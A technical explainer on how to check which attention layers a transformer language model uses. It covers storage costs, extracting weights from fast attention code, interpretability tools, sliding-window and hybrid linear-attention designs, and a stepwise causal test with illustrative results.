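Most of these studies used one kind of prompt to identify which layers matter, but the same model can use different layers for another kind. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* reports that in GPT-2, information from earlier tokens reaches the last position at around layers 10 to 15 when the model recites memorised text, but at around layer 30 when it recalls a fact about a subject. Someone who tested only recitation could conclude that attention in layer 30 hardly matters, even though a test of factual recall would suggest it is important.

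Mathematics is the most common exception. In earlier work that Csordás and colleagues cite, removing half of a model's layers caused little loss on a broad test of knowledge but a larger loss on maths problems. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments show a similar difference between naming capitals and adding single digits. Anyone who wants to switch off late attention, or ignore it in an explanation, would first have to repeat the test on their own task, with enough prompts to include cases where the model has to retrieve information from the text again.

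## Planning the check in a large model

The first problem in repeating these tests on a large model is storage. Suppose a model has 80 layers of 64 heads and reads 8,192 tokens. Each head has one weight for every pair of positions, so the full attention patterns have 80 × 64 × 8,192² entries. At two bytes per entry, that is about 687 GB for a single prompt. Omitting the entries for later positions, which a decoder masks, still leaves about 344 GB.

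Many questions need far less. To see where every head attends as the model produces the first token of its answer, one row per head is enough, or about 84 MB. The gap widens with the length of the text:

| Tokens | Full patterns | One row per head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 43 GB | 21 MB |
| 8,192 | 687 GB | 84 MB |
| 131,072 | 176 TB | 1.3 GB |

Attention rollout needs more than one row because it follows information through every position. But it averages the heads first, so it needs only one table per layer, or about 11 GB for 80 layers at 8,192 tokens. For measures that need every head, one can calculate a single layer's patterns (8.6 GB), reduce them to a few numbers per head, and delete them before starting the next layer.

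### Getting weights out of fast attention code

Large models usually run on fast attention code such as Flash Attention, which never stores the table of attention weights. It works through the keys in blocks and, for each query, keeps the largest score so far, a sum of exponentials, and a weighted sum of the values.

In the earlier example of "the cat sat", the three scores at "sat" were 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the first block holds "the" and "cat". The largest score is 2, the sum of exponentials is e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135, and the weighted sum of the values is (0.135, 3). The second block adds e⁻¹ = 0.368 for "sat", which brings the sums to 1.503 and (0.503, 3.368). Dividing the second by the first gives (0.335, 2.240), the same output as before, but the code has never calculated the weight of 0.665 on "cat". If a later block contains a larger score, the code rescales both sums and continues.

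The simplest way to get the attention weights is to switch to slower code that does build the table. The library described in *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) requires this "eager" code to show them.

The alternative is to keep the fast code, save the queries and keys, and recompute only the rows of interest. If the 80-layer model has 8 key heads per layer with 128 numbers per key, the keys for 8,192 tokens take up about 1.3 GB. The recomputation has to include everything the model does to the scores, such as rotating queries and keys by position or adding a built-in sink. A good check is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values and compare the result with the head's actual output, which it should match.

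Anyone willing to modify the attention code can also collect summaries as it runs. For scores s with Z = Σ eˢ, the entropy of a row is

log Z − (Σ s·eˢ) / Z

Both sums can be accumulated block by block. For "sat", they are 11.107 and 17.496, which gives an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Computing the total weight on a passage takes only one more running sum, over the passage's tokens.

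### Tools and the access they need

Most open tools work with models in the format used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains standard code for running them. Dumas's library gives the parts of different models the same names, so the same analysis can run on GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. In the version he describes, support for attention weights was still unfinished for a few models, including GPT-OSS.

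Software updates can also spoil results without causing an error. Dumas reports that one Hugging Face update changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, from a container holding an array to the array itself, which introduced silent bugs into many interpretability experiments. His library therefore checks every model it loads, for example by testing that attention weights add up to 1 and that editing an activation changes the output.

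TransformerLens, an older library, used to reimplement every model, and small differences from the original could introduce errors. Version 3.0 added a system that wraps the original code instead and supports 48 architectures, according to its release notes (2026). *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, from TransformerLens, gives the size of a layer's attention scores as texts × heads × positions × positions, so saving them for every layer would take the full 687 GB in the example above.

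Other tools add a visual display. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows each head's attention map next to a map of what the head contributes. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on a single machine with models of up to 30 billion parameters. *HeadVis* calculates scores and patterns for every head in advance, so researchers can examine the most extreme heads first. Luger and colleagues released its display as open source, but users have to build the part that runs their own model. The hosted demo covers every head of Gemma 3 1B. The website Neuronpedia offers QK attributions for Qwen3-1.7B.

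Apart from the hosted demos, all of these need the model's weights. Users of a closed model can't see its attention, but they can still change a sentence in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the sentence matters, but not which layers use it.

### Layers that differ by design

Comparing layers is only fair if they could have behaved alike, and in many recent models they couldn't.

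**Sliding windows.** In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If the window is 1,024 tokens and the evidence is 3,000 tokens back, every head in the layer gives it zero weight, whatever the model has learned. The information can still reach the current position if a lower layer has moved it to a position within the window.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that windows also change where sinks appear. In models that read both images and text, they looked for image tokens outside the object in question that received at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image. Gemma-4-12B, which uses sliding windows in most of its layers, had about four such tokens per image. In the layer where they were strongest, these tokens received 63% of the attention from the question's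 tokens to the image.

These sinks were in the sliding-window layers, where the question was too far from the usual text sink to attend to it. In the full-attention layers, no image token received a large share of the attention. When the researchers shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, between a third and half of the question's attention in the windowed layers moved back to the text.

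Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers, so ignoring them would discard information the model uses. In most of the other models studied, sinks contributed almost nothing, and removing them barely changed the answers. The experiment doesn't show which tokens become sinks in a long prompt without images.

**Linear attention.** A linear-attention layer compresses the tokens so far into a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. It has no table of weights over earlier positions to plot. Hybrid models combine such layers with a few ordinary attention layers, called softmax layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and that only 4 of Granite-4.0-H's 40 layers are softmax layers. It also lists Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear as hybrids.

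They gave these models eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. They cut off Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, after each layer in turn. The model chose among the eight values no better than chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer.

The three linear layers just below layer 19 determined which pair it attended to. When the researchers replaced the output of layers 16 to 18 at the final position with the output from a prompt about a different key, the model gave the value of that other key in 99% of cases. Further tests showed that these layers mainly shape layer 19's query rather than its keys. A plot of layer 19 would show attention on the right pair, but the layers that selected the pair have no attention pattern to plot.

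The last softmax layer, layer 31, did not follow this signal. Zeng and colleagues list the layers that did for six sizes of Qwen3.5, and the list includes the final layer only in the two smallest.

In many models, several heads share keys and values but have their own queries. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer and only 4 sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own attention pattern, but changing one set of values affects seven heads. Some designs also share keys and values between layers, so one edit can change several layers.

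GPT-OSS has a built-in attention sink, an extra option that absorbs attention, and it alternates windowed and full-attention layers. Before comparing attention patterns across layers, it therefore helps to list each layer's type, window and shared parts.

### Scoring every layer, then testing a few

Checking only a sample of layers saves less work than it seems to. If a function sits in three adjacent layers and a researcher checks every eighth layer from a random starting point, the chance of finding it is 3/8. To be sure of finding it, the researcher would have to check every third layer.

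Checking layers at regular intervals is especially risky when the model's design also repeats. In Qwen3.5-9B, every fourth layer from 3 to 31 uses softmax attention. Checking layers 0, 8, 16 and 24 would find no attention patterns, and checking 7, 15, 23 and 31 would miss layer 19.

The depth at which a pattern appears can also depend on the prompt. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, recorded the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so it can't explain the sinks at layer 3. A check of layer 5 with a single prompt would therefore lead to a different conclusion depending on the prompt.

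Since one row per head takes only 84 MB, it makes more sense to score every head in every layer and save the expensive interventions for the candidates. Here is an illustrative budget for 100 prompts in the 80-layer model, counting only the changed runs:

| What to change | Runs |
|---|---|
| Every head separately | 512,000 |
| Every layer separately | 8,000 |
| 40 high-scoring heads and 40 random ones | 8,000 |

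The random heads show how large an effect to expect from heads with no special score. They should come from the same layers as the candidates, so that depth affects both groups alike. Testing whole layers also identifies components that matter but don't attend to the target, such as the linear layers in Qwen3.5.

One way to test a whole layer is to set its query and key matrices to zero. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* and recorded how far average accuracy fell across three retrieval benchmarks. Without biases, every attention score is then zero, so each head averages the values of all the positions it can attend to. The layer still produces an output, so the test measures the loss of selective attention rather than the loss of the layer.

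Their study is mostly about hybrids, but they also used this test on ordinary transformers such as Mistral-7B to choose the quarter of layers that mattered most for recall. The paper describes the procedure but gives no scores for individual layers, so it doesn't show where recall happens.

A score near zero is interpreted as a sign that the layer is redundant, which doesn't mean it is idle. When Zeng and colleagues removed the contribution of layers 16 to 18 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers found the answer.

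Testing layers one by one can also miss what they do together. Replacing the output of layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never redirected the answer, but replacing all three nearly always did. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing one block of three wasn't enough, and the researchers had to replace several blocks at once. It is therefore worth testing groups of neighbouring layers before ruling any of them out.

### From small models to large ones

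A plan that takes less compute is to find the important layers in a small model and look at the same relative depth in a large one. In an early study at scale, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) tried standard interpretability techniques on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and showed only that the methods carry over. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, summarises the result as mixed, since the techniques still worked but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented.

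Whether layers also carry over between model sizes depends on the model family. Venkatesh removed heads from three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5 to find which head mattered most for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zeng and colleagues' results give the first softmax layer that follows the signal for the requested pair. The table counts layers from 0 and converts them to relative depth.

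| Model | Layers | Layer found | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | 28 | 0 | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B | 24 | 15 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | 32 | 19 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 39 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 27 | 70% |

Relative depth works well for Qwen3.5, where the layer stays between 63% and 70% of the way through the model while the number of parameters grows more than fortyfold. In Pythia, it works for the two larger models but not the smallest. In Qwen2.5, the most important head is in the last layer of the small model but the first layer of the large one, so a researcher who relied on the small model would check the wrong end of the large one.

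The first layer may prepare something that every task needs, so the Qwen2.5 result probably doesn't mean that the larger models keep track of names in layer 0. Removing layer 0 also ruined retrieval in the models Zeng and colleagues studied, yet replacing the output of Qwen3.5-9B's first block with one from a prompt about another key never changed the answer. Venkatesh's control, which removed a random head from the middle layers, can't rule out that explanation. Removing other heads from layer 0, or testing an unrelated task, would be a better control.

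Venkatesh argues that sharing keys and values concentrates a function in fewer heads, which would make large models easier to study. One ablation was enough to do 80% of the possible damage on the name task in every Qwen2.5 model, compared with two to five in Pythia. But if each ablation in Qwen2.5 removes a shared set of values, as the paper's description suggests, it disables six query heads at once in the 1.5B model, half of the layer's heads. The difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia would then partly reflect how ablations are counted. The two were also trained on different data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of this from the effect of sharing keys and values.

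Findings can also differ between versions of one model. Wu and colleagues found the same retrieval heads in base models and their chat versions, but Zhou and colleagues found that further training on worked solutions to maths problems can damage retrieval. After this training, the accuracy of HypeNet-9B, a hybrid model, fell from 67.2% to 9.4% on one needle test with about 256,000 tokens. Ordinary instruction training raised it to 78.4%.

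In the smaller HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 heads in layer 33 attended to nearer tokens after the maths training than before it. Restoring the old query and key matrices in the softmax layers often recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that changes in where heads attend caused some of the loss. An attention map from before such training may therefore be wrong for the finished model.

### A full check of one claim

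A model's final layer may attend to the evidence sentence even if the model doesn't use that sentence, or uses it mainly through other layers. A plot of final-layer attention is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the sentence. The tests below separate these possibilities, starting with the one that needs the least compute.

The check needs questions whose answer depends on one sentence in a document. Each question also needs a second version of the document in which that sentence supports a different answer with the same number of tokens, such as "1931" instead of "1954". Half of the questions are reserved for the last step.

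1. **Change the evidence.** Run both versions and see whether the answer changes. As controls, change an unrelated sentence of the same length, and ask the question without the document to find answers the model already knows.
2. **Measure final-layer attention.** First confirm that the last layer has an attention pattern and that its window reaches the sentence. Then record each head's attention from the last token of the prompt, weighted by the size of the value vectors so that empty sinks don't dominate. Compare the evidence with equally long sentences, and repeat the test with the evidence in other places.
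3. **Score every other layer in the same way.** This shows whether the last layer is unusual and which layers to test next.
4. **Swap the vectors at the evidence sentence just before the last layer.** Take them from the second version of the document. The position that produces the answer can receive this change only through the last layer's attention. Repeat the swap at lower layers for comparison.
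5. **Block the last layer's attention from that position to the evidence.** As a control, block another sentence that gets about as much attention. Then block the evidence in groups of neighbouring layers, both with and without the last layer.
6. **Repeat the tests on the remaining questions** without choosing new heads or layers.

| Test | Supports the claim | Limits it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
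| 1. Change the evidence | The answer follows the new evidence | Only some answers do | The answer stays the same |
| 2. Final-layer attention | The evidence gets more than matched sentences wherever it stands | Only a few heads favour it, or only in some places | Any sentence in that place gets as much |
| 3. Other layers | The last layer stands out | Many layers attend to it as strongly | These scores can't refute the claim |
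| 4. Swap the vectors | The answer follows the new vectors | The scores shift but the answer stays | Only swaps at lower layers have an effect |
| 5. Block attention | The right answer's score falls much more than in the control | It falls only if other layers are blocked too | It falls no more than in the control |
| 6. New questions | The results repeat | They repeat for one type of question | The effect disappears |

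If the first test fails, the rest are unnecessary, because the model isn't using the sentence. If blocking attention in the last layer has no effect, no later attention layer can be compensating, but the last layer may still be a backup for earlier ones. If it is, blocking both lowers the score more than blocking only the earlier layers.

Here are illustrative results for an 80-layer model, with layers numbered from 1. The score is how far the original answer leads the altered one:

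| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Evidence altered in the document | −3.0 |
| Vectors swapped just before layer 80 | 3.7 |
| Vectors swapped just before layer 45 | −1.9 |
| Attention to the evidence blocked in layer 80 | 3.8 |
| Attention to the evidence blocked in layers 45–55 | 0.6 |
| Attention to an unrelated sentence blocked in layers 45–55 | 3.9 |

Altering the evidence lowers the score by 7, so the model uses the sentence. Swapping the sentence's vectors just before the last layer, layer 80, lowers the score by only 0.3, or 4% of that drop, while the same swap before layer 45 lowers it by 5.9, or 84%. The model therefore uses the sentence largely through attention in layers 45 to 55. The last layer's attention to it makes little difference, so the original claim needs rewording even if the plot of layer 80 correctly shows attention on the evidence. The claim would hold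 for these questions if the swap before layer 80 had lowered the score to −2 and blocking that layer's attention had caused a similar drop.
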